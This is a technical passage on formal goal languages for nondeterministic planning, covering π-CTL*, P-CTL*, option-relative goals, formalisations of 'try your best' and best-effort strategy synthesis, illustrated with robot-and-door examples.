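Users often want an agent to do something else if its main task becomes impossible. For instance, if the robot cannot get into the room, it should report the fault. In 2002, two years before π-CTL\*, Ugo Dal Lago, Marco Pistore and Paolo Traverso designed a language for goals like this, which they thought existing temporal logics could not express. Its basic goals are DoReach p, TryReach p, DoMaint p and TryMaint p. The operators And, Then, Fail and Repeat combine these, so the robot's goal could be written "TryReach inside Fail DoReach reported".

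For each goal, the language defines which finite paths of the policy end in success and which end in failure. A policy satisfies the goal if none of its paths end in failure. The definitions use finite paths because Fail has to identify when the agent should turn to its second goal. A robot that keeps pushing an unreliable door never reaches that moment, however many pushes have failed, because the next push may work.

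Baral and Zhao translated most of the basic goals into π-CTL\*. TryReach p becomes the strong cyclic formula, DoReach p becomes the strong formula, and And becomes ∧. They credited the 2002 work with being the first to raise these problems, but they had several objections to the language:

- It has no evident way to state close variants of its own goals. A user may want p to stay true once the agent has reached it (A_pol◇□p), or may only need p to be possible at the start (E_pol◇p).
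- It restricts how operators can be nested, and it makes it difficult to combine new goals with those that planners had already written in temporal logic.
- "p Then q" is satisfied if p and q are both true at the start, which Baral and Zhao found counterintuitive.
- TryMaint p and DoMaint p accept exactly the same policies, although trying to maintain something sounds weaker than maintaining it.

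The first two objections are strong. The complaint about Then also applies to π-CTL\*. Baral and Zhao's formula for reaching p and afterwards q is A_pol◇(p ∧ A_pol◇q). Since "eventually" includes the present, the formula is also true if p and q both hold at the start. A user who wants q to come later has to add a "next" operator.

Their remedy for TryMaint does not work either. They suggest A_pol□E_pol□p, which requires that from every state the agent reaches, there is a possible path on which p is always true. A path includes its starting state, so p must be true at every state the agent reaches. This makes the formula equivalent to A_pol□p, which they wanted to weaken. A_pol□E_pol◇□p is weaker, because it lets p fail for a time as long as the agent may still restore it for good.

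Baral and Zhao also noticed that DoMaint and TryMaint stop being interchangeable inside a Fail goal, and counted this against the language. The behaviour can reasonably be defended, because two goals can have the same set of policies that never fail but differ in when a failing policy counts as having failed. That timing doesn't matter when a goal stands alone, but inside a Fail goal it determines when the fallback begins.

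### Fallback goals and the rest of the domain

For an agent that should pursue p for as long as p is possible and then pursue q, Baral and Zhao give the formula

A_pol□((E◇p → E_pol◇p) ∧ ((¬E◇p ∧ E◇q) → E_pol◇q)).

At every state the agent reaches, if the domain offers a path to p, the policy must leave p possible. If the domain offers a path to q but not to p, the policy must leave q possible. For example, if p is "inside" and q is "reported", a robot that kicks the door, enters if it opens and reports the fault if it jams meets this goal.

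The conditions "E◇p" and "¬E◇p" have to be about the domain. If they were about the policy, a robot could meet the goal by reporting the door straight away without touching it. Its policy would include no path into the room, so "¬E◇p" would be true even if the robot could have got in.

This protection changes what kind of goal the formula expresses. Its simplest part is E◇inside → E_pol◇inside. A robot that stands still in front of the closed door fails this condition if a push might open the door. It passes if the door is too stiff to push, nobody answers the bell and the robot has no way to kick, because E◇inside is then false. The robot's outcome set is the same in both cases, a single trajectory on which the door stays closed, so no fixed collection G can give both results.

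This never happens with formulas that use only A_pol and E_pol, because the outcome set determines whether they are true. Their truth value for the kick must be the same whether or not the caretaker is on duty.

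## The view that a goal depends on the initial state and the transition function

Baral and Zhao's fallback formula can accept an outcome set in one domain and reject it in another, so it cannot represent a fixed collection of outcome sets. In the "What is a Goal?" section of the dissertation, Zhao proposes that a goal is a mapping from the initial state and the transition function to the acceptable outcomes.

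### The argument for a mapping

Zhao describes the earlier notions of a goal as absolute, because the standard they set for a trajectory does not depend on the agent's options. But people often ask for the best of what is available. For example, when someone asks a post office for its fastest service, which service they get depends on what that office offers.

An agent's options depend on where it starts and on what its actions can do. If the initial state or the transition function changes, policies may become available or disappear. Zhao concludes that a goal which refers to the best available option has to be a mapping g from each pair (s,Φ) to the outcomes that are acceptable there. The value g(s,Φ) may be a set of trajectories, for use with the subset rule, or a collection of outcome sets. Collections can express everything that the subset rule can, so it is enough to consider them.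 A policy π meets g from s if

Out(π, s) ∈ g(s,Φ).

The mapping also makes precise what it means for a formula to express a goal. For a given s and Φ, a π-CTL\* formula picks out the outcome sets of the policies that make it true in s. The formula expresses g if the collection of these sets equals g(s,Φ) for every s and every Φ. A formula that matches the goal in one building but not in another therefore does not express it.

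The argument gives little support for its step from what people ask for to what a goal is. The post office's customer may have a fixed ranking of services by speed, so that only the choice depends on which services are on offer. Even so, Zhao's definition is useful because it lets us say exactly what it would mean for a goal to depend on the available options.

### A test for absolute and option-relative goals

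Zhao treats every goal, including LTL goals, as a mapping. The value of ◇□inside changes when the caretaker goes home, but only because the domain then allows fewer trajectories. So a change in a mapping's value does not by itself make the goal depend on the available options in any interesting sense.

Zhao gives no formal definition of "absolute", but one is easy to supply. Let Menu(s,Φ) be the menu at s in Φ, that is, the collection of outcome sets that the agent's policies make available, and suppose that a goal accepts only things on the menu. A goal g is absolute if there is one fixed collection G such that, for every s and Φ,

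g(s,Φ) = G ∩ Menu(s,Φ).

A goal is *option-relative* if some outcome set is available in two domains but acceptable under the goal in only one.

Every goal is either absolute or option-relative, but not both. If g is absolute, an outcome set on two menus is either in G or not, so g accepts it on both menus or on neither, and g is not option-relative. Now suppose g is not option-relative, and let G contain every outcome set that g accepts anywhere. Every outcome set that g accepts at s in Φ is then in G and on the menu there. Conversely, if an outcome set is in G and on the menu at s in Φ, then g accepts it somewhere, and since g is not option-relative, g also accepts it at s in Φ. The equation therefore holds, and g is absolute.

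To show that a goal is option-relative, then, one needs a single outcome set, two domains that offer it, and two different verdicts.

### Two domains that share an action

Baral and Zhao give an example with exactly these parts. Both domains have two states, s₁, where p is false, and s₂, where p is true. In both, taking action a₂ in s₁ may lead to s₂ or leave the agent in s₁, and the agent can always do nothing. Only the first domain has another action, a₁, which always leads from s₁ to s₂. No action leads out of s₂.

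If s₁ is the corridor and s₂ is the room, a₂ is an attempt to get in that may fail harmlessly, and a₁ is a method that always works. The goal is to guarantee p if that is possible, and otherwise to keep p reachable. Starting in s₁, a memoryless agent has these options:

| Action in s₁ | Outcome set | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| nop | stay in s₁ forever | unacceptable | unacceptable |
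| a₂ | reach s₂ after any number of attempts, or never | unacceptable | acceptable |
| a₁ | go straight to s₂ | acceptable | not available |

In the first domain, a₁ guarantees p, so an agent that uses a₂ needlessly risks never reaching p. In the second domain, nothing guarantees p, and repeating a₂ at least keeps it reachable. The outcome set of a₂ is the same in both domains, but using a₂ is acceptable only in the second, so the goal is option-relative.

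The verdict on a₂ in the first domain holds only if endless failure is possible. Under the fairness assumption, a₂ also guarantees p, so the contrast disappears.

A version with the kicking robot avoids this difficulty. Suppose the door is too stiff to push, and the robot's goal is to guarantee getting in if it can, and otherwise to make getting in possible. Kicking is unacceptable while the caretaker is on duty, because ringing is certain to work, but it is the best the robot can do once the caretaker has gone home. Kicking can jam the door permanently, so it doesn't guarantee entry even under fairness.

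A defender of absolute goals could respond by adding information to the states. If every state records whether the caretaker is on duty, the corridor with a caretaker and the corridor without one are different states, and the kick has a different outcome set in each. A fixed collection can then include one outcome set and exclude the other. This works for any option the designer anticipates. But if the building later gets an intercom, someone has to add a fluent for it and rewrite the collection, whereas the goal "guarantee it if you can" needs no revision. The states would also contain facts about what the agent can do, which Φ is supposed to describe.

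### Why π-CTL\* cannot state the goal

Baral and Zhao use the two domains to prove that no π-CTL\* formula expresses "guarantee p if possible, otherwise keep p reachable". They credit the proof to the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz.

Let π be the policy of taking a₂ in both states. The main step is to show that every π-CTL\* formula has the same truth value in both domains under π. The proof is by induction on the depth of the formula, like the one about CTL\*. It is simplest to prove the claim for s₁ and s₂ together, because the temporal operators can move from one to the other. The earlier reasoning covers everything except the path quantifiers:

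- A and E cover all the paths in the domain. In both domains, s₁ can be followed by s₁ or s₂, and s₂ only by itself. Action a₁ gives the agent a second way to move from s₁ to s₂, but a₂ could already lead there, so a₁ adds no new sequence of states.
- A_pol and E_pol cover the paths that can occur under π. The policy uses only a₂, which has the same possible results in both domains.

A formula that expressed the goal would have to be false at s₁ under π in the first domain, where a₂ is unacceptable, and true at s₁ under π in the second. No formula can meet both conditions, so none expresses the goal.

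The same argument applies to the kicking robot. Ringing the bell adds no new sequence of states, because a kick can already lead from *closed* to *open*.

π-CTL\* fails here for a different reason from CTL\*. In the choice and chance domains of the previous section, CTL\* could not tell whether the agent or the environment picks the next state. π-CTL\* can, at least for the policy that the agent follows: when p is true only in s₂, A_pol○p is true at s₁ for the policy that chooses s₂, and false for the only action in the chance domain. What it cannot describe is a policy that the agent is not following. In the first of Baral and Zhao's domains, the formula would have to take account of a₁ while the agent uses a₂.

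In 2006, Baral and Zhao openly relied on intuition to say which policies satisfy the goal in each domain. Zhao replaced intuition with a mapping whose values are stated for the two domains, so a formula either matches those values or does not. This makes the inexpressibility result fully formal, but the result is open to the same objection as the proof about CTL\*, because it starts from a goal that varies with the domain.

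Part of the result holds despite that objection. The statement "some policy guarantees p" is true at s₁ in the first domain and false at s₁ in the second, so π-CTL\* cannot express it. The statement describes what the agent can do, and even someone who defends absolute goals needs it to decide when to settle for less than a guarantee. P-CTL\*, Baral and Zhao's next language, adds quantifiers over policies to express such statements.

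### Goals that depend on the available paths

π-CTL\* can already express some option-relative goals. One is E◇p → E_pol◇p ("if p is possible, keep it possible"), which is the simplest part of the fallback formula.

This formula needs no quantifiers over policies because a single path is enough to make p possible. If there is a path from s to a state where p is true, there is one that never visits the same state twice. A memoryless policy can choose, in each state along this path, an action that may lead to the next state. So a path to p exists if and only if some policy makes p possible.

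Whether an action guarantees p depends on all of its possible results, but the set of paths in the domain does not show which steps belong to the same action. π-CTL\* can refer to the paths available to the agent, but it cannot group them by policy.

Other option-relative goals do not involve doing one's best. Zhao gives the formula A_pol□E◇p for an agent that must stay among states from which p is reachable but need not ever reach it. For example, a guard robot might have to wait outside a room while remaining able to enter in an emergency. The same behaviour, waiting at the door, is acceptable as long as there is some way in and unacceptable if there is none, because the user cares about what remains possible.

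Even CTL\* goals can depend on the domain in this way. The robot that must always be within two steps of a charging station may follow the same route in two buildings and satisfy the goal in only one, because a locked door cuts off the charger in the other. Planners therefore accepted some option-relative goals before "try your best", when they started to use E to describe side branches.

### Dependence on the initial state

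The same gamble can be acceptable from one initial state and unacceptable from another, even if the actions and their effects stay the same. Two states in Zhao's main example, here called *near* and *far*, show this.

| State | Action | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| near | safe action | p |
| near | gamble | p, dead end |
| far | gamble | p, dead end |
| far | bad action | dead end |

The agent can never reach p from the dead end. Suppose the goal is to guarantee p if possible and otherwise to make it possible. An agent that starts in *near* must take the safe action, so the gamble is unacceptable. An agent that starts in *far* has no better option than the gamble, so the gamble is acceptable.

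By the test above, this difference alone does not make the goal option-relative. Every trajectory records its initial state, so outcome sets from different initial states are never the same. A fixed collection can therefore include the outcome set of the gamble from *far* and leave out that of the gamble from *near*. More generally, for any single domain, one G can contain every outcome set that the goal accepts from each initial state. This always accounts for dependence on the initial state, so only dependence on Φ can make the goal option-relative.

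The initial state matters even to a user who cares only about p. In both gambles, p is false at first and then either becomes true or stays false forever, so a description in terms of p alone doesn't distinguish them. To judge whether the agent should have gambled, the user has to know which state it started in.

Zhao also wants the standard to change as the agent acts. In the full example, the agent starts in an earlier state, from which it may reach *near* or *far*. It cannot guarantee p at the start, but if it happens to reach *near*, the user may insist on a guarantee from then on. A goal can require this by applying its condition in every state the agent reaches, as though each were a new initial state.

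Reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards instead of pursuing a stated goal, has a close parallel. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers *modal tasks*, in which the reward for an action depends on the transition function as well as on the state and the action. In one example, the reward depends on whether the agent can still get back to its initial state. In any single environment, some ordinary reward function is equivalent to the modal one. But if the modal reward really depends on the transition function, no ordinary reward function is equivalent to it in all environments. Likewise, a test in a single building cannot show whether a robot's goal is absolute or option-relative.

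### Dependence on the agent's abilities

The initial state and the transition function do not fully determine an agent's options. Two agents in the same state, with the same actions, may differ in the kind of policy they can follow, which Zhao calls the *policy structure*.

In the four-state example near the start, an agent had to reach p and then q, and it could succeed only by acting differently on its second visit to s₁. Suppose the instruction is "guarantee p and then q, if you can". An agent with memory can guarantee this, so it must, whereas a memoryless agent can't and therefore satisfies the instruction whatever it does. Both agents can stand still, but doing so is acceptable only for the memoryless one.

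Zhao therefore allows the policy structure 𝒫 as a third input and writes the goal as g(s,Φ,𝒫). Comparing all the sets of trajectories in the transition graph would not be enough, because this agent may have no policy that can produce the best set. With the third input, a user can give the same instruction to several agents without knowing how each one works.

Allowing more policies does not always change whether the original ones are acceptable. In the first of the two domains with a₁ and a₂, an agent with memory could try a₂ twice and then switch to a₁. This policy is acceptable because it guarantees p, but repeating a₂ forever is still unacceptable.

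The drawback of this flexibility is that judging an agent requires more information. Besides the policy and its possible effects, an observer may need to know everything the agent could have done instead.

### When p is impossible

If the robot starts in front of a jammed door, E◇inside → E_pol◇inside is true whatever the robot does. In their 2004 paper, Baral and Zhao accept this consequence and count the agent as having achieved the goal "even if it does nothing". In the slides *Formulating "Trying Ones Best"*, Baral, Lifschitz and Zhao (2005) go through their example state by state and advise giving up at the dead end. By 2006, Baral and Zhao were presenting this as an advantage because it made goal specifications "adaptive to domains".

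It sounds odd that a robot can get credit for a task that it has not even attempted. But there is a good reason to count hopeless states as satisfactory, which has to do with bad luck. Suppose the door is still working but too stiff to push, there is no caretaker, and the goal is

A_pol□(E◇inside → E_pol◇inside).

The robot's best policy is to kick the door and enter if it opens. The kick may jam the door, and A_pol□ also applies the condition in *jammed*. If the condition were false there, the goal would reject the kick, even though kicking is the robot's only chance of entering. A goal that applies its condition throughout can therefore accept reasonable gambles only if the condition is true in the states where a gamble has failed.

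The robot cannot satisfy this formula by making its task impossible. If it had an action that was certain to jam the door, a policy of using that action would fail in the first state, where getting inside is still possible but the policy rules it out. The formula does allow needless risks. When the caretaker is on duty, both kicking and ringing satisfy it, since both leave success possible at the start. To rule out kicking, the goal must also require guaranteed success whenever some policy can guarantee it.

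A more serious problem is that when success is impossible, "try your best" accepts every policy, not just doing nothing. The robot may wait, wander off or keep kicking the jammed door. The user can rule out some policies by adding restrictions, such as □¬damaged.

The user also learns less about the result under Baral and Zhao's notion of satisfaction. If a robot satisfies A_pol◇inside, the user knows that it will get into the room, but a robot that satisfies "try your best to get inside" may be in the room or in the corridor, and the user has to ask which. It also matters who decides that the task is impossible. Zhao describes an agent that need not act at all, provided it can convince the user that it is unable to reach p. This claim of inability covers every policy the agent has, so it is harder to check than a claim to be in the room. An agent with a faulty model of the building may sincerely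 believe that it can't get inside and give up when it could have succeeded.

Option-relative goals do not have to accept every policy when p is impossible. The goal from the two-domain example requires the agent to keep p reachable whenever it cannot guarantee p. No policy can do that in front of a jammed door, so the goal accepts no policy there. It also accepts none in the building with the stiff door and no caretaker, because the kick might make p unreachable. The view that goals depend on the options therefore allows g(s,Φ) to be either the whole menu or empty when p is impossible.

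Some later work agrees with "try your best" on this point. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023), which uses a version of LTL for finite trajectories, calls a strategy best-effort if no other strategy available to the agent strictly dominates it. When success is impossible, no strategy does better than any other, so all of them qualify. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) notes that best-effort strategies always exist.

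A designer who wants the agent to do something useful after giving up can add a fallback. The formula in the previous section only requires the policy to leave q possible, but Baral and Zhao also give a stricter one:

A_pol□((E◇p → E_pol◇p) ∧ (¬E◇p → A_pol◇q)).

If p is "inside" and q is "reported", a robot that finds the door jammed must make sure it reports the fault, and standing still is no longer acceptable. The fallback is an ordinary guarantee with no allowance for circumstances, so if the robot's radio is also broken, no policy meets the goal.

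## How "try your best" is written as a comparison of policies

π-CTL\* cannot refer to policies that the agent is not following, so Baral and Zhao extended it to P-CTL\*, which adds the quantifiers EP ("there is a policy from here") and AP ("for all policies from here").

### Quantifiers over policies

As in π-CTL\*, the truth of a formula depends on a state s, the transition function Φ and the policy π under test. The new quantifiers work as follows, where f is any state formula:

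- EP f is true for (s, Φ, π) if there is a policy π′ such that f is true for (s, Φ, π′).
- AP f is true for (s, Φ, π) if f is true for (s, Φ, π′) for every policy π′.

Each policy π′ must map every state to an executable action. AP f is equivalent to ¬EP ¬f, so one of the two quantifiers would be enough.

EP in effect replaces the policy under test with another one, and any A_pol or E_pol within its scope refers to the replacement. For example, EP A_pol◇inside is true if the robot has some policy that is certain to get it into the room. While the caretaker is on duty, the formula is true in *closed* because the robot could ring and enter, even if it is kicking the door instead.

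In the formula EP A_pol◇p → A_pol◇p, the first A_pol refers to some policy, and the second refers to the policy under test. The formula therefore means "if you can guarantee p, do so". If EP applied to the whole implication, both would refer to the same policy, and the formula would always be true.

P-CTL\* can express the goal that defeated π-CTL\*, "guarantee p if possible, otherwise keep p reachable":

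A_pol□((EP A_pol◇p → A_pol◇p) ∧ (¬EP A_pol◇p → A_pol□E_pol◇p)).

### Why EP alone does not make a goal

Suppose a user gives the robot the goal EP A_pol◇inside. While the caretaker is on duty, every policy meets this goal, including standing still, because the formula's truth value doesn't depend on π. If the caretaker has gone home and the door is too stiff to push, no policy meets it. The formula describes the robot's situation without specifying what the robot should do. Baral and Zhao therefore use such formulas only as parts of larger formulas. They require goals to consist of formulas that begin with A_pol or E_pol, joined by "and", "or" and "not".

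This rule is only a rough guide, because what matters is whether changing the policy π can change the formula's truth value. The rule allows A_pol EP A_pol◇inside, although the first A_pol makes no difference to the formula and its truth value still doesn't depend on π. It also excludes EP A_pol◇inside → A_pol◇inside, a sensible instruction to guarantee entry if that is possible at the start. Baral and colleagues used goals of this kind in their 2005 slides.

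### A domain with five states

Baral and Zhao illustrate the language with a domain in which p is true only in s₄. The agent starts in s₁. (The labels are unrelated to those in the two-domain example.)

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a₁ | s₂, s₃, s₅ |
| s₁ | a₆ | s₅ |
| s₂ | a₂ | s₄ |
| s₂ | a₅ | s₂, s₄ |
| s₃ | a₃ | s₃, s₄ |
| s₃ | a₄ | s₄, s₅ |

The agent can also do nothing in any state, and this is its only option in s₄ and s₅. Action a₂ is like ringing the bell, a₃ and a₅ are like pushing the door, and a₄ is like kicking it. State s₅ is a dead end, like a jammed door. The states *near* and *far* in the previous section are simplified versions of s₂ and s₃ that leave out the actions the agent can safely retry.

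The next table shows what the agent can achieve from each state before it reaches p, and which actions achieve it.

| State | Guarantee p | Always keep p reachable | Make p possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | no | no | a₁ |
| s₂ | a₂ | a₂, a₅ | a₂, a₅ |
| s₃ | no | a₃ | a₃, a₄ |
| s₅ | no | no | no |

From s₁ the agent may reach p but can't guarantee it, because a₁ may lead to the dead end. It can't guarantee p from s₃ either, since a₃ may fail every time and a₄ may lead to the dead end, but it can at least keep p reachable by repeating a₃.

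### Three conditional goals

Each of the three familiar standards gives a conditional goal, which requires the agent to meet the standard wherever some policy could:

- Weak: A_pol□(EP E_pol◇p → E_pol◇p)
- Strong cyclic: A_pol□(EP A_pol□E_pol◇p → A_pol□E_pol◇p)
- Strong: A_pol□(EP A_pol◇p → A_pol◇p)

Of the three conditions that begin with EP, π-CTL\* can express only the first, which is equivalent to E◇p because some policy makes p possible whenever there is a path to p. Baral and Zhao incorrectly state that π-CTL\* cannot express any of the three.

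They compare five policies, which do nothing in any state without a listed action.

| Policy | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | Weak goal | Strong cyclic goal | Strong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | met | met | met |
| π₂ | a₁ | a₂ | a₄ | met | fails in s₃ | met |
| π₃ | a₁ | a₅ | a₃ | met | met | fails in s₂ |
| π₄ | a₁ | a₅ | a₄ | met | fails in s₃ | fails in s₂ |
| π₅ | a₆ | – | – | fails in s₁ | met | met |

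The weak goal applies in s₁, where a₁ makes p possible. Policies π₁ to π₄ use a₁ there and also leave p possible in s₂ and s₃. Policy π₅ leads directly to the dead end, so it fails.

The strong cyclic goal applies in s₂ and s₃. Both actions in s₂ satisfy it, but only a₃ does in s₃, so π₂ and π₄ fail this goal. The strong goal applies in s₂, where a₂ guarantees p but a₅ could be repeated forever without reaching p, so π₃ and π₄ fail this goal. In s₄, p is already true, so every policy passes.

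Policy π₅ meets the strong and strong cyclic goals by avoiding every state where they apply. Either goal on its own would therefore let an agent ruin its chances of success at the start, and only the weak goal prevents this.

Only π₁ satisfies all three goals, and Baral and Zhao offer their conjunction as a formal version of "try your best to reach p". No unconditional standard selects only π₁. From s₁, none of the five policies satisfies A_pol◇p or A_pol□E_pol◇p, while the first four satisfy E_pol◇p.

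A user who doesn't need the best policy can leave out one of the conditions. The weak and strong goals together accept π₁ and π₂, which suits someone who insists on guaranteed success when it is possible but otherwise accepts a risk of failure. The weak and strong cyclic goals together accept π₁ and π₃, which suits someone who wants to avoid dead ends and is happy for the agent to keep retrying. Neither π₂ nor π₃ is better overall, since π₂ makes the better choice in s₂ and π₃ does in s₃.

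A formula that uses "not" as well as "and" can single out any one of the five policies. For example, the strong goal combined with the negation of the strong cyclic goal accepts only π₂. Joining such formulas with "or" gives a goal for each of the 32 possible subsets of the policies. These goals show how finely the language can distinguish policies, though most would make strange instructions because they require the agent to fall short somewhere.

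Baral and Zhao also claim that no π-CTL\* formula accepts only π₁. For this one domain, the claim is too strong. They assume that other fluents distinguish the states, so a formula can mention s₂ and s₃ by name:

E_pol◇p ∧ A_pol□(s₂ → A_pol◇p) ∧ A_pol□(s₃ → A_pol□E_pol◇p).

This accepts π₁ and rejects the other four. But the writer must work out in advance what the agent can achieve from each state, and again for every new domain. The version with EP doesn't have to be rewritten for each domain. Zhao later acknowledged that π-CTL\* might separate some of these policies in this domain, but argued that quantifying over policies is more intuitive.

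### How the standard rises and falls

Policies π₁ to π₄ all begin with a₁, so they differ only in what the agent does after a lucky outcome. If the conditions applied only at the start, the strong and strong cyclic goals would impose no requirements, and an agent following π₄ would count as trying as hard as one following π₁. The operator A_pol□ prevents this by applying the conditions again in every state the agent reaches.

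At the start, the agent only has to make p possible, but it must then guarantee p if it lands in s₂ and keep p reachable if it lands in s₃. In s₅, it has no further requirements to meet.

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) applies a similar idea to systems that react continuously to their environment. It distinguishes levels of cooperation between the system and its environment, and calls an implementation "maximally cooperative" if it achieves the highest possible level at every point. If a higher level becomes possible during a run, the system should switch to it.

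Zhao describes a procedure for finding π₁ that builds a set of states backwards from s₄. It first adds s₂, because a₂ is certain to lead to s₄. It then adds s₃, from which a₃ gives a strong cyclic policy, and finally s₁, from which a₁ may lead to a state already in the set. As written, the procedure reports failure unless the set ends up containing every state, so it would fail on this example, where s₅ never enters the set. It would succeed here if it checked only whether the set contains the initial state.

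Like the strong cyclic formula, these goals restrict what the agent does after success. Replacing A_pol□f with A_pol(f W p) makes the same correction here.

The three goals treat policies that meet the same standard as equally good. Suppose one action leads to s₂ or the dead end, and another leads to s₃ or the dead end. Both make p possible and neither keeps it reachable throughout, so an agent may choose either, provided that it then does its best in s₂ or s₃. The first action seems better because s₂ offers a guarantee, but it might also be much more likely to lead to the dead end, and Φ doesn't include the probabilities needed to decide between them. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* instead compares strategies directly.

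### An operator for preferences

Zhao also proposes a shorter notation for these goals, using the operator ⊵ for "is preferred to". A policy satisfies f ⊵ g if it achieves the best available of four results, listed from best to worst: both f and g, f alone, g alone, or neither. If no policy can achieve f or g, every policy satisfies f ⊵ g, so a user who insists on at least one of them must also require f ∨ g.

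"Try your best" then becomes

A_pol□((A_pol◇p ⊵ A_pol□E_pol◇p) ⊵ E_pol◇p).

Zhao gives the example of a surgeon who must choose the best remaining option at each stage of surgery. The operator cannot express anything that P-CTL\* cannot, because EP can express which of the four results are available, but it lets a user state a preference without spelling out every case. Preferences can also depend on circumstances. A commuter may prefer walking in dry weather and the bus in the rain, and the preference can change if it starts to rain on the way.

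### Keeping a guarantee in reserve

Some goals need quantifiers over policies even though they do not ask the agent to do its best. A robot may have to reach a place B while always having a way to guarantee that it can recharge. If "charger" means that the robot is at a charging station, the goal is

A_pol((EP A_pol◇charger) U at_B).

The robot only has to avoid places where it would have no sure way of reaching a charger, and need not visit one. The earlier charging goal in CTL\* used E, so it was satisfied if a path to a charger existed, even if the robot could follow that path only by luck. If the nearest charger were behind a door that the robot could open only by kicking, E◇charger would be true, but the robot might jam the door and run out of power.

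Baral and Zhao write this goal with □ after the first A_pol, which makes it stricter than their description suggests because the robot must be able to satisfy the "until" condition again at every later moment. A robot that reached B and never returned would fail. With or without □, the guarantee that the robot can recharge may end when it reaches B, because "until" does not require the guarantee to hold at that moment. To ensure that the robot can still recharge from B, the user has to replace at_B with at_B ∧ EP A_pol◇charger.

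### Fallbacks when there is no guarantee

Baral and Zhao give another formula for an agent that should maintain p if it can guarantee doing so, and otherwise maintain q until p becomes true:

A_pol□((AP E_pol¬□p → A_pol(q U p)) ∧ (EP A_pol□p → A_pol□p)).

The condition AP E_pol¬□p means that p may fail at some point whatever policy the agent follows. It is the negation of EP A_pol□p, so exactly one of the two conditions holds at every moment.

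For example, p might mean that a main pump is running and q that a backup pump is running. If the main pump might break down, the agent must run the backup whenever the main pump is off. But q U p also requires the main pump to start again eventually. If it is beyond repair, no policy meets the goal, even if the backup could run forever. Replacing U with the weaker W removes the requirement that the main pump start again.

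A third goal concerns an agent that wants to reach either p or q, but prefers p. It must always leave at least one of them possible. If it can guarantee p, it must do so, and if it can guarantee only q, it must guarantee q:

A_pol□(E_pol◇(p ∨ q) ∧ (EP A_pol◇p → A_pol◇p) ∧ ((¬EP A_pol◇p ∧ EP A_pol◇q) → A_pol◇q)).

The published formula lacks the first ◇, so it requires p or q to be true at every moment, including the start. Even with the ◇ added, its requirements can conflict. Suppose a courier robot should hand a parcel to the recipient if it can, and otherwise leave it at the front desk. On the way to the desk, it may or may not meet the recipient.

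At the start, the robot can guarantee delivery to the desk but not to the recipient, so the formula requires every trajectory to end with the parcel at the desk. If the robot then meets the recipient, it can guarantee personal delivery, and the formula requires that too. The robot has only one parcel, so no policy satisfies the goal. The sensible policy is to hand over the parcel if the recipient appears and otherwise take it to the desk. Changing the last requirement from A_pol◇q to A_pol◇(p ∨ q) makes this policy satisfy the goal.

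When an agent has two targets, a new opportunity may require it to abandon something that it was previously required to guarantee. This conflict doesn't arise with a single target p, because if the agent starts with only a hope of reaching p and later guarantees it, the guarantee also fulfils the hope.

### Agents with and without memory

EP covers only policies the agent can follow, which in P-CTL\* are the memoryless ones. Zhao defines another language, P_σ-CTL\*, which has the same formulas but allows policies to depend on the history.

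The difference matters in the four-state example of reaching p (true in s₂) and then q (true in s₄), where the agent has to make different moves on its two visits to s₁. An agent with memory can use the following policy, which covers both ways back from s₂:

| States so far | Next move |
|---|---|
| s₁ | go to s₂ |
| s₁, s₂ | leave s₂ |
| s₁, s₂, s₃ | return to s₁ |
| s₁, s₂, s₁ | go to s₄ |
| s₁, s₂, s₃, s₁ | go to s₄ |

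The formula EP A_pol◇(p ∧ ◇q) is therefore true at the start for the agent with memory and false for the memoryless one. So the instruction "guarantee p and then q, if you can" allows only the memoryless agent to stand still.

Such a reversal requires quantifiers over policies. Zhao points out that a memoryless policy meets the same π-CTL\* goals whether or not the language also allows history-dependent policies. In P-CTL\*, additional policies can make EP true where it was false, so an existing policy may become unacceptable even though its outcome set has not changed. In the five-state domain, allowing memory does not change the verdicts on π₁ to π₅, because an agent does not need memory to reach a single target as reliably as possible.

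Checking the conditions again in every state is also more complicated for goals with several stages. Suppose the agent with memory has visited s₂ and is back in s₁, ready to go to s₄. If the instruction applies afresh there, the agent can still guarantee p and then q, so it must visit s₂ again. The same requirement applies every time it returns to s₁, so no policy can satisfy it.

A designer can avoid the problem by adding a fluent that records whether p has been true. The target is then a single condition, that q is true and p has been true before. The agent can check its options against this condition in every state without restarting the task. The two visits to s₁ also become visits to different states, so even a memoryless agent can succeed if it can observe the new fluent.

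## "Best effort" defined by dominance between strategies

P-CTL\* expresses "try your best" by listing three standards and requiring the agent to meet each one wherever some policy could. Researchers in *reactive synthesis*, the automatic construction of programs that respond to an environment, instead compare the agent's options directly with one another. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin developed this approach in *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021).

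### Environment strategies and dominance

In this field, a history-dependent policy is called a *strategy*. An *environment strategy* determines which of the possible next states follows each sequence of actions by the agent. In the corridor, for example, one environment strategy opens the door on the third push but jams it if the robot kicks. It determines the result of the kick even if the robot never kicks. An agent strategy and an environment strategy together produce exactly one trajectory.

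Let φ be a condition on trajectories, such as ◇p. Strategy σ₁ *dominates* strategy σ₂ if:

- σ₁ achieves φ against every environment strategy against which σ₂ achieves it, and
- σ₁ also achieves φ against at least one environment strategy that defeats σ₂.

A strategy is *best-effort* if no other strategy dominates it. The idea comes from game theory, where such strategies are sometimes called admissible. While the caretaker is on duty, ringing and entering dominates kicking, because ringing always works and a kick may jam the door. When the caretaker has gone home and the door is too stiff to push, kicking is best-effort and dominates standing still. The user only has to state φ, because the comparison with other strategies is part of the definition of best effort.

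### Winning, pending and losing histories

Applying this definition directly would mean comparing infinitely many strategies, but an equivalent test can be applied to one history at a time, where a history is the sequence of states and actions so far. Under a given strategy, a history has one of three values, from best to worst: *winning* if every possible continuation achieves φ, *pending* if some do and some don't, and *losing* if none does. A strategy is best-effort exactly when every history it can produce has the best value that any strategy could give that history. The agent must therefore guarantee success whenever it can, and otherwise keep success possible whenever it can.

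A best-effort strategy must pass this test because any strategy that fails it is dominated. If σ gives some history h less than the best value, we can change what σ does from h onwards so that h gets its best value. The new strategy does exactly as well as σ against environments that never lead to h. Against those that do, it either always succeeds where σ sometimes fails, or sometimes succeeds where σ never does.

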